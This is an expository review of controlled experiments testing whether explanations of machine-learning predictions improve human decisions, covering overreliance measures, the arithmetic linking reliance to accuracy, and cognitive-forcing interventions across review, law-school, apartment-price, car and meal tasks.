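# Do explanations of machine-learning predictions improve human decisions? Controlled experiments and the cost-benefit account of decision aids

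## What the experiments compare and how they measure a good decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model makes a prediction about a case and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a model may estimate whether a patient will soon be back in hospital or whether a defendant will reoffend, but the doctor or judge makes the final decision. The model is a decision aid, a tool that supplies information, calculation or advice to the person who decides. Because such models make mistakes, their designers often add an explanation of why the model made the prediction. They hope this will help people accept the good predictions and reject the bad ones.

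Researchers have run many controlled experiments to test whether explanations improve people's decisions, and the explanations have often made less difference than they expected. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suspect that effort accounts for some of these results, since people have little reason to check an explanation when checking it takes as much work as the task itself. Evaluating that idea requires knowing what the experiments compare and what they count as a good decision.

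Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used the usual set-up. They recruited 320 people online and gave half of them records of real secondary-school students. Each record listed a dozen facts, such as study time, health and the parents' education, and came with a prediction of "Pass" or "Fail" from the language model GPT-4o. Some participants also saw a short argument for the prediction, generated by the model. Participants then chose pass or fail themselves, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and learned whether they had been right, which is called outcome feedback. Each person did this 20 times after six practice rounds. The other half did the same with census records, judging whether a person earned more than a certain income. The researchers knew each student's real result and each person's real income, so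 they could score every choice.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution, one of several forms of explanation, marks the parts of the input that counted most towards the prediction. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, for instance, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) highlighted the words in a beer review that had led a model towards classifying it as "positive" or "negative".

An explanation by similar examples shows other cases alongside the new one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether fat made up more than a given share of a meal, and showed them photographs of four other plates that a simulated AI had put in the same category.

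A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, the model would have predicted a pass if the student had studied five more hours a week. Written reasoning is a prose argument for the answer, written by a human expert or, as in the student task, by a language model.

### Three conditions

Whether an explanation helps depends on the comparison. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, divided 300 people among three conditions. One group worked alone, one saw only an AI prediction (the prediction-only condition), and one saw the prediction and a simple if-then rule explaining it. In each condition, half the people judged whether a defendant would reoffend and half judged whether a person had a high income.

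On the income task, both groups with AI help did better than the people who worked alone, but the group with explanations did not do reliably better than the group with only predictions (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, no condition differed reliably from any other. The experimenters point out that without the prediction-only condition, they could reasonably have concluded from the income task that explanations improve decisions.

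The nutrition experiment illustrates how large this mistake can be. People who judged the plates alone were right 46% of the time, people with predictions 68%, and people with predictions and explanations 74%. Comparing only the first and last groups would show a gain of 28 points, but 22 of those points came with the prediction and only 6 with the explanation. This split is rough because the groups had 18, 19 and 65 members. The difference between prediction alone and prediction with explanation is the relevant measure of whether explanations help, both in a single experiment and in the pooled results of many.

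The comparison is fair only if both groups receive equally good predictions, and experimenters check or arrange this. They can also show each participant the prediction first and the explanation afterward. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles first unaided, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, and adding the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%).

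### Accepting, rejecting and relying

Overreliance is accepting an AI's prediction when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones. An experiment's overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong predictions that people accepted.

Some researchers define these terms differently. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) define over-reliance as accepting a larger share of all recommendations than the share that is right, for example nine in ten from an AI that is right seven times in ten. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a person over-relies if they first had the right answer, then saw wrong advice and switched. It is stricter because when a person and an AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person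 relied on the AI.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten scored only the final decision against the AI's advice, while ten others used measures that depend on a first answer. Asking for a first answer has drawbacks, as Schoeffer and colleagues note, because people may cling to it and many real decisions do not begin with an unaided judgment.

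Complementary performance means that a human and an AI together decide better than either would alone. An explanation can improve people's decisions even when the AI would do better alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved human accuracy, and in those with comparable figures, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the human and AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

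### From reliance to accuracy

The student task and many others offer only two options. Someone who rejects a wrong "Pass" has thereby chosen the correct "Fail". So a final decision can be right in just two ways: the person accepted a right answer, or rejected a wrong one. If p is the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, then

accuracy = p × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers rejected).

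Suppose that p = 0.80, and take three groups of people who use this AI differently.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 85% | 50% | 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 78% |
| More deference | 90% | 55% | 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 81% |
| Better discernment | 85% | 25% | 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 83% |

The deferential group accepts more of the AI's answers than the starting group does, both right and wrong. The gap between its two acceptance rates is still 35 points, so by that measure it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its overreliance is worse. Yet its accuracy is three points higher, because four in five of the AI's answers are right and accepting more of them helps overall. The discerning group gains five points by judging the answers better. It rejects three quarters of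 the AI's errors and still accepts all the good advice that the starting group took.

When both acceptance rates rise by the same amount d, accuracy rises by d × (2p − 1), where p is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, each percentage-point rise in acceptance adds 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. If it is right half the time, the rise adds nothing, and if it is right less often than that, accuracy falls. An experiment with a highly accurate AI can therefore show a benefit from any explanation that makes people accept the AI's advice more often, even if the explanation is bad.

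A person who accepts every answer the AI gives scores exactly what the AI scores, here 80%. The starting group scores 78% because it loses 12 points by rejecting 15% of the right answers and gains only 10 by rejecting half of the wrong ones. To beat the AI, people must correct more errors than they introduce. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will not, on average, do better than the AI alone, whatever share of its advice they take. They also show that people cannot beat the AI if they accept too few of its answers. With an AI that is 90% accurate, anyone who accepts fewer than 80% of its answers must score below it.

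When people make only a few decisions, they can outscore the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI gets seven of ten answers right, a person who accepts seven of the ten at random has an 18% chance of outscoring it. Luck may therefore explain some of the cases in which individuals in a study beat the AI. In the experiment of Alufaisan and colleagues, 14 of the 200 people with AI help outscored the AI, and ten of those 14 were doing the reoffending task with predictions but no explanations.

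Accuracy alone, then, cannot distinguish people who defer to the AI from people who judge which of its answers are right, and neither can the overall acceptance rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people accept two thirds of its answers, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they accept. Distinguishing the two groups requires separate acceptance rates for the AI's right and wrong answers.

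Separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong can change how we interpret the results. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people saw explanations alongside the answers of an AI that was right about 67% of the time. The figures they recovered imply that people accepted about 85% of the AI's right answers and 87% of its wrong ones, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was within the range of chance.

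The formula also makes sense of the results of the student and income tasks. Marusich and colleagues found that written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not significantly change their accuracy. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of the cases. If people followed both its right and wrong answers five percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only two points, which is hard to detect with 40 people in a group.

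When a question has more than two options, a person can reject a wrong answer and then pick another wrong one, so the calculation has to count wrong answers replaced by the right one instead of wrong answers rejected. Cohen and colleagues report the rates at which people accepted right answers and corrected wrong ones on multiple-choice logic questions, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who read a language model's reasoning accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. These rates give an accuracy of 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%, which matches the observed accuracy.

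These measures count every mistake equally. When accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice, a score that weights mistakes by their harm is better, and Schoeffer and colleagues work one out. Most researchers still report unweighted accuracy.

### Trust and reliance

Experimenters often ask people how much they trust the system, but the answers are not a reliable sign of how well it helps them. Trust, an attitude, can occur without reliance, a behaviour, and vice versa. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said AI was bad at mathematics but still used it for their work because nobody else was available to ask at two in the morning.

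A trust rating does not measure the quality of decisions, even where trust and reliance rise together. In the nutrition experiment, some explanations showed similar plates and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 on a five-point scale, against 3.44 with similar plates), but they also accepted more of its errors. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% with similar plates. Overall accuracy hardly differed, so a researcher who looked only at trust and overall accuracy would probably have picked the ingredient lists.

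The ratings also changed with the task. Buçinca and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in which people guessed what the AI would decide, a task often used in this field in place of real decisions. These participants trusted the similar plates more and did equally well with both kinds of explanation. The researchers think that guessing the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. If they are right, experiments that use such substitute tasks can miss how people treat explanations when making real decisions.

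A rise in trust is hard to interpret because it can accompany both accuracy and overreliance. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a rating of how people related to the AI, which included questions about trust, correlated with accuracy (0.26) and almost as strongly with overreliance (0.22). We would expect this pattern if people simply deferred to an AI that is usually right.

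Ratings can be informative. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), what people said about their advisers mostly matched how much they followed their advice. However, participants who received no feedback did not adjust how much they relied on each assistant, even though they correctly judged that a helpful one had said fewer incorrect things than the less helpful ones.

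## Product reviews, law-school questions and apartment prices: explanation against bare prediction

An explanation can help people correct an AI only if they know enough to do so. In most of the earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. Whatever misled the AI probably misled the participants too, so they may have had few chances to catch a mistake. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose an AI about as accurate as its users and tested whether explanations would help the two together be more accurate than either alone, which is called complementary performance.

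### Matching the AI to its users

The researchers set three tasks. In two, online workers read 50 reviews, either of beers or of books, and judged whether each was mostly positive or negative. In the third, workers answered 20 practice questions for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools. Each question tested reasoning about a short argument and offered four answers.

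In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews right, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the law-school questions. The researchers then selected reviews on which their AI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model, was right 84% of the time, making eight mistakes in each set. On the law-school questions it was right 65% of the time, making seven mistakes.

Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. On the review tasks they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. Somebody who accepted every AI answer would have scored 84%, so participants had to beat the AI to earn a bonus. The researchers recruited 1,626 people in all, and about 100 completed each condition.

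The group without explanations saw the AI's answer and its percentage confidence. This makes it harder to show that explanations help than if the group had seen the answer alone, because people can already take low confidence as a sign that the AI may be wrong. Low confidence was a good sign of error on the reviews, where seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set fell among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Some participants turned the percentage into a rule, such as accepting any answer with confidence above 85%.

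The other groups also saw an explanation. A one-sided explanation supported only the AI's answer, for example by highlighting the words that counted most towards "positive". A two-sided explanation also highlighted, in another colour, the words that counted against that answer. An adaptive explanation was one-sided when the AI's confidence was high and two-sided when it was low, so that people would see the opposing evidence when they were most likely to need it.

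Most of the highlights came from LIME, a program that estimates each word's influence in a single case by fitting a simple model to the AI's predictions for slight variations of that case. Machine-made highlights confused people in the pilot, so the researchers added an adaptive version in which one researcher chose a short, convincing phrase for each side.

No program could produce reasonable explanations for the law-school questions, so people wrote them all. One researcher condensed the practice book's explanation of each right answer to at most two sentences, then wrote an argument of similar length and tone for every wrong answer. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants therefore read a competent argument for it.

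### Higher accuracy, with or without explanations

People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI working alone. On the beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, against 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. In relative terms, their accuracy was 20.1% higher than unaided people's on the law-school questions, but only 2.2% higher on the book reviews.

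Adding explanations to the predictions brought no reliable further gain. With one-sided explanations, accuracy on the beer reviews was 88% (p = 0.24 for the difference), and the other two tasks also showed no reliable gain. Two-sided and adaptive explanations did no better, even when people had written them. The experiment would very probably have detected a true gain of three percentage points on the beer reviews, because it was large and scores on that task varied little from person to person.

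On the beer reviews, 53% of participants who saw human-chosen highlights found the explanations useful, compared with 38% of those who saw machine-made highlights in the same adaptive format. The two groups' accuracy did not reliably differ.

On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, one-sided explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether or not they were correct. This raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed.

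The book reviews were an exception, since people with one-sided explanations did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easy to spot, so participants soon learned to discount the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the participants on this task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on the beer reviews and 11% on the law-school questions. One participant stopped taking its advice on book reviews after it had led to two wrong answers. Another, working on beer reviews, made several mistakes alone and then followed the AI every time.

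The evidence here for indiscriminate acceptance comes from two of the three tasks and only fifteen wrong answers. It would be weak on its own, but later experiments with other material found much the same thing.

The two-sided explanations achieved one of the researchers' aims by making people agree with the AI less often on the reviews where its confidence was low. But the AI was right on 18 of those 25 reviews, or 72%. If people's acceptance rate there drops by ten percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, their accuracy on those reviews falls by 10 × (2 × 0.72 − 1) = 4.4 points. Accuracy rises only if most of the answers they newly reject are wrong. Giving both sides may sometimes help people reject the wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), one such explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while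 some other explanations made people accept more of both.

### Showing the whole model

Highlighted words and short arguments justify one answer at a time. Another approach is to show people how the model turns facts into a prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the selling prices of apartments with a model's help.

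The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw a clear model, which showed the fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw an opaque model, which showed only the predicted price. All participants saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers made the two versions predict the same price in all but one case, so the conditions differed almost only in how the model was presented.

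In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments in New York and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A fifth group had no model. The averages below, from the version published in 2021, cover the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error in own estimate |
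|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Opaque, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Opaque, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| None | – | – | $331,000 |

People could predict the clear two-feature model's prices far better than those of the other models, so they had understood something about it. But their own estimates were only about as accurate as with the opaque eight-feature model, and differed from the model's price by about as much. Having a model helped a great deal, whether or not participants could see inside it. They would have done better still by copying the model, whose average error was about $200,000.

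The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced small apartments with many bathrooms. The researchers invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Participants should have marked the model's price down, but people with clear models lowered it less. With two features, their estimates averaged $1.48 million, compared with $1.36 million for people with opaque models. With eight features, the averages were $1.38 million and $1.25 million. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to a tenth.

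In the third experiment the harm disappeared. This time about 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, and revised their estimates afterward. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

The result is 0 for someone who ignores the model, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway to its price and 1 for someone who adopts its price. People gave similar weight to the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. People with clear models were also no worse than the others at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

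Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the change. People who started from the apartment may have noticed its odd layout, which a screen full of numbers had hidden in the first two experiments. Or people with the clear two-feature model may have accurately guessed the model's inflated price in those experiments and then stayed close to that guess.

In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers dropped the guessing step and warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, estimates still averaged $1.43 million with the clear model and $1.32 million with the opaque one. With the warning, they averaged $1.27 million with either model.

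The harm therefore occurred even without the guessing step. The result is consistent with the idea that the numbers distracted people, but does not prove it. The researchers did not record where participants looked, and a warning that names the problem would help anyone who had missed it, whatever the reason. The finding is also limited to laypeople, one simple kind of model and a few unusual apartments.

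### Car prices in 2026

Two recent experiments asked people to judge car prices with help from an AI, which was right half the time in the first and three quarters of the time in the second. The first, *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), examined whether explanations also increase harmful uses of advice. In it, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000.

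About half the participants saw a feature attribution from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each fact about the car shifted the prediction, and in which direction. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make half its answers in the experiment wrong. Participants received no feedback.

The researchers counted how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (a harmful switch) and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (a helpful switch). Over the twelve cars, people averaged 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones, so on balance the advice made their decisions worse.

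The evidence against explanations is indirect. After the twelve decisions, participants rated how well they could follow the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who had seen explanations felt somewhat better able to follow the reasoning. In the researchers' statistical model, this feeling was directly associated with fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who felt this way also tended to see the AI as competent and responsible, and those two beliefs were associated with more harmful switches (+0.428 combined). Overall, feeling able to follow the reasoning was associated with more harmful switches (+0.173).

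This is much weaker evidence about the explanations themselves. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could be chance in a sample of 200 people. Only the explanations were assigned at random, and participants gave their ratings last, so some may have called the AI competent because they had just followed it. Feeling able to follow the reasoning had almost the same net association with helpful switches (+0.174) as with harmful ones, so the data fit a general readiness to switch better than a particular attraction to bad advice.

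Being generally ready to accept the AI's answers helps when the AI is usually right, as it was in the second experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 gave them answers that were right 75% of the time, and half the participants also read its explanations.

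The explanations raised the share of right answers that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong answers that they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Because 75% of the answers were right, these figures imply a gain in accuracy of 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about three percentage points, which matches what Mishra and colleagues observed. The gain was statistically significant in their planned test (p = 0.025), but they found no sign that people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, and would have reached 75% by accepting every answer.

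Some participants also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and the other on the technical details. People followed the AI more often when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right.

### Why visible reasons do not expose errors

The review, law-school and car experiments give good evidence that explanations can raise acceptance of an AI's answers without improving people's judgment of them. The apartment experiments also give evidence that seeing how a model works can make a large error harder to notice. These experiments do not establish why people who can see the reasons fail to use them to catch mistakes.

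Some explanations give no sign that the prediction is wrong. A reader who sees a good argument for a wrong law-school answer can reject it only by working through the question, and the positive words that the AI highlights in a negative review do appear in it. The apartment model's fault, however, was visible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used its $350,000 per bathroom to work out which apartments it would overprice. Participants with the clear model could see the same number, but they were trying to estimate a price, while the researchers were looking for cases where the model would fail.

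Few people seem to use explanations to check an AI's reasoning. When Bansal and colleagues classified participants' accounts of how they had used the AI, 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them. Only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% used them to get through the text faster. Checking was especially rare on the law-school questions, and the researchers suggest this may be because it took more work there. Later experiments on the effort of verification tested that possibility directly.

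People may also read an explanation instead of checking the AI's output. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were deciding on. The researchers took this as a sign that people studied the explanation instead of verifying the plan, although acceptance rates did not change significantly. Matschak and colleagues propose instead that people feel less need to check when they hold the AI responsible for the outcome.

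These accounts are compatible, and the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them. Bansal and colleagues also point to timing, because their participants saw the AI's answer and its justification before trying the problem and so had little chance to think independently. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this, because the harm from clear models disappeared when people made their own estimates first. But that experiment also dropped the guessing step and shortened the practice, so the change in order may not fully explain the result.

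## Interventions that force people to think before accepting the AI's answer

If people accept bad advice because they never stop to examine it, a better explanation may not help much, so a designer could try making them stop instead. Researchers who take this view usually start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking based on habits and rules of thumb from slow, deliberate thinking, which people use sparingly because it takes effort. Fast thinking works well for most everyday decisions, and experts depend on it too, but it leads to predictable errors.

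Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, apply the theory to AI advice. They argue that people rarely examine each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. An explanation can then do harm just by being there, because people take it as a sign of competence. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, provide some evidence that people do not read explanations closely. They were surprised to find that participants in an online experiment often spent little time on the explanation.

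Anchoring may add to the problem. An anchor is a starting point that pulls later judgments towards it, so someone who sees the AI's answer before studying the case may not move far enough from it, even if they read the explanation carefully.

### The meal experiment

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgments. Both are forms of cognitive forcing, which makes people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea to AI advice and tested it on a harder nutrition task than the one about fat content.

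Online workers saw a photograph of a meal. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so a random guess had about a 1% chance of getting both right.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates. It explained each suggestion by giving the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate. Participants could catch this mistake by comparing the AI's list with the photograph.

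The researchers compared three forcing designs with giving people no AI and with showing them the advice and explanation at once. One version of the immediate display added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. In the first forcing design, people answered on their own and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

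The analysis covered 199 people. Each worked through two blocks of twelve scored meals, with a different design in each block, and the AI was wrong on three meals per block. The results of the three forcing designs did not reliably differ, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
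| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole replacement right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole replacement right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing people to think before accepting the AI's answer cut overreliance on its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. On meals where the AI had missed the right ingredient, people who were forced to think found it more than three times as often as those who were not, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

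Overall accuracy did not reliably change, which suggests that forcing people to think also made them miss some good advice. The researchers did not report how often people rejected right answers, but the averages allow a rough estimate. When people saw the advice immediately, they must have found the right ingredient on about 72% of the meals where the AI was right, since 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 8% = 56%. With forcing, the same calculation gives about 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say the experiment reduced reliance on right predictions. Some of this drop may have come from people who never clicked to see the advice.

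On these figures, forcing people to think first lowers accuracy by five points when the AI is right and raises it by nineteen when the AI is wrong. The two effects cancel out if the AI is right about 79% of the time. If the same rates held with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by 2.6 points. That loss might still be worth accepting where overreliance does more harm than underreliance.

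Everyone in the experiment who received advice also received an explanation. The results therefore cannot establish whether making people think first led them to use the explanations, or whether a prediction without an explanation would have worked as well after the same delay.

### Who gains, and who dislikes it

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the direct comparison only partly supports this. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 when the advice appeared immediately). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance.

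The other evidence is correlational. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system more did worse, while people who found the task difficult were better at finding the right ingredient. Some of this may be reverse causation, since people who notice the AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

The researchers also used a four-item questionnaire to measure need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, the forcing interventions raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. The share also rose from 3% to 6% among people low in it, but that rise could be due to chance.

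This evidence that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think is fairly thin. On the choice of ingredient alone, both halves gained reliably and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The researchers analysed each half separately, and a significant gain in only one half does not prove that the two differ. The evidence of dislike was clearer, as people high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice, while people low in it rated the two about the same.

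### Later tests

Answering first had the opposite effect in at least one later experiment. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to judge from university records whether students would graduate or drop out. The simulated AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the other half answered before seeing it. Some people in each half also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction.

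People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had more than 50% higher odds of accepting it when it was wrong, and explanations did not reliably change this. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the advice.

The kind of error may also matter. In the meal experiment, the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph, so people who thought first could notice the mistake. The student records contained no such clue, and the researchers had chosen at random which cases the AI would get wrong. People's first answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI's, so someone unsure of a case had some reason to switch to the AI's answer.

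In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested showing the AI's advice only on request and having people answer before seeing it. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict, and did so on 27% of the pairs where they had the choice. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the verdict appeared immediately. They did slightly worse on pairs the AI had judged correctly, and any gain on the others was too small to distinguish from chance.

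In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only when it contradicted them. They switched in 44% of these disagreements. Overall accuracy again matched accuracy with immediate advice, but people made the same mistake as the AI more often, in 2.8% of all decisions compared with 2.1%. In about two thirds of those cases, they had made the mistake on their own, so nothing prompted them to reconsider.

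Forcing designs have also had discouraging results in clinical decisions. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, requiring physicians to give an independent assessment did not improve their oversight of a diagnostic AI and made them slower.

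The effect of these interventions might also fade with repeated use. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that most experiments last a single session. People who see the same prompt every day may learn to get past it without thinking, as they do with repeated computer warnings. Employers who measure output by speed also have little reason to keep a tool that slows each decision.

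### Partial explanations

Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the explanation, so they have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines, each marked with its length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. All participants received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

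Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People high in need for cognition gained more from the explanations and performed better.

This result is evidence against the idea that explanations mainly make people more likely to accept the answer, because the full explanation should then have done the most harm. It is also weak support for forcing people to think. A partial explanation requires more thought than a full one but gives less information, and here the missing information seems to have mattered more. In both tasks people can check a suggestion themselves, by adding up the lengths along a route or rereading a corrected sentence. This may be why explanations worked better here than with the reviews and the law-school questions.

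### Overriding a bias or changing the price

Buçinca and colleagues interpret their result to mean that people habitually accept the AI's answer through fast thinking, and that forcing interrupts this habit by making them think slowly. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that forcing changes how much effort or time people save by accepting the answer. Normally, a person who accepts it at once saves the whole effort of solving the problem. A person who must answer first has already spent most of that effort, and a person who must wait can't save time by hurrying. People may then think more because they gain much less by not thinking.

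Both readings assume that people dislike mental effort. Buçinca herself argues in her doctoral dissertation, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, that ready-made decisions and explanations encourage fast thinking because people can adopt them with minimal effort. The readings differ on whether people adjust to the effort and benefit in each situation or follow a habit that largely ignores both until something interrupts it.

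Much of the evidence fits both the habit explanation and the cost-benefit account. People high in need for cognition may break the habit more easily, or they may mind the effort less because they enjoy it. The button in the meal experiment looks like a better test, because a click takes almost no time or effort compared with a 30-second wait. If only time and effort mattered, the button should have had a smaller effect. The designs did not reliably differ, but each had only a fraction of the 199 participants, and the button also hid the advice from anyone who did not click.

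In maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger bonus for right answers reduced overreliance on the AI, even though nothing forced people to think before accepting its answer. This favours the cost-benefit account, though a dual-process theorist could reply that a bonus is one of the things that trigger slow thinking.

A sharper test would separate the effect of when the advice appears from the effect of the time saved by accepting it. Suppose two groups must spend at least 30 seconds on every case, so neither can save time by accepting the AI's answer quickly. One group waits 30 seconds before the answer appears. The other sees it immediately but cannot move on until the 30 seconds are over. If people over-rely on the AI to save time, both groups should accept fewer wrong answers than people who are free to hurry, and by about the same amount. If they over-rely on it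 because of anchoring, the group that waits before seeing the answer should accept fewer wrong answers than the group that sees it immediately.

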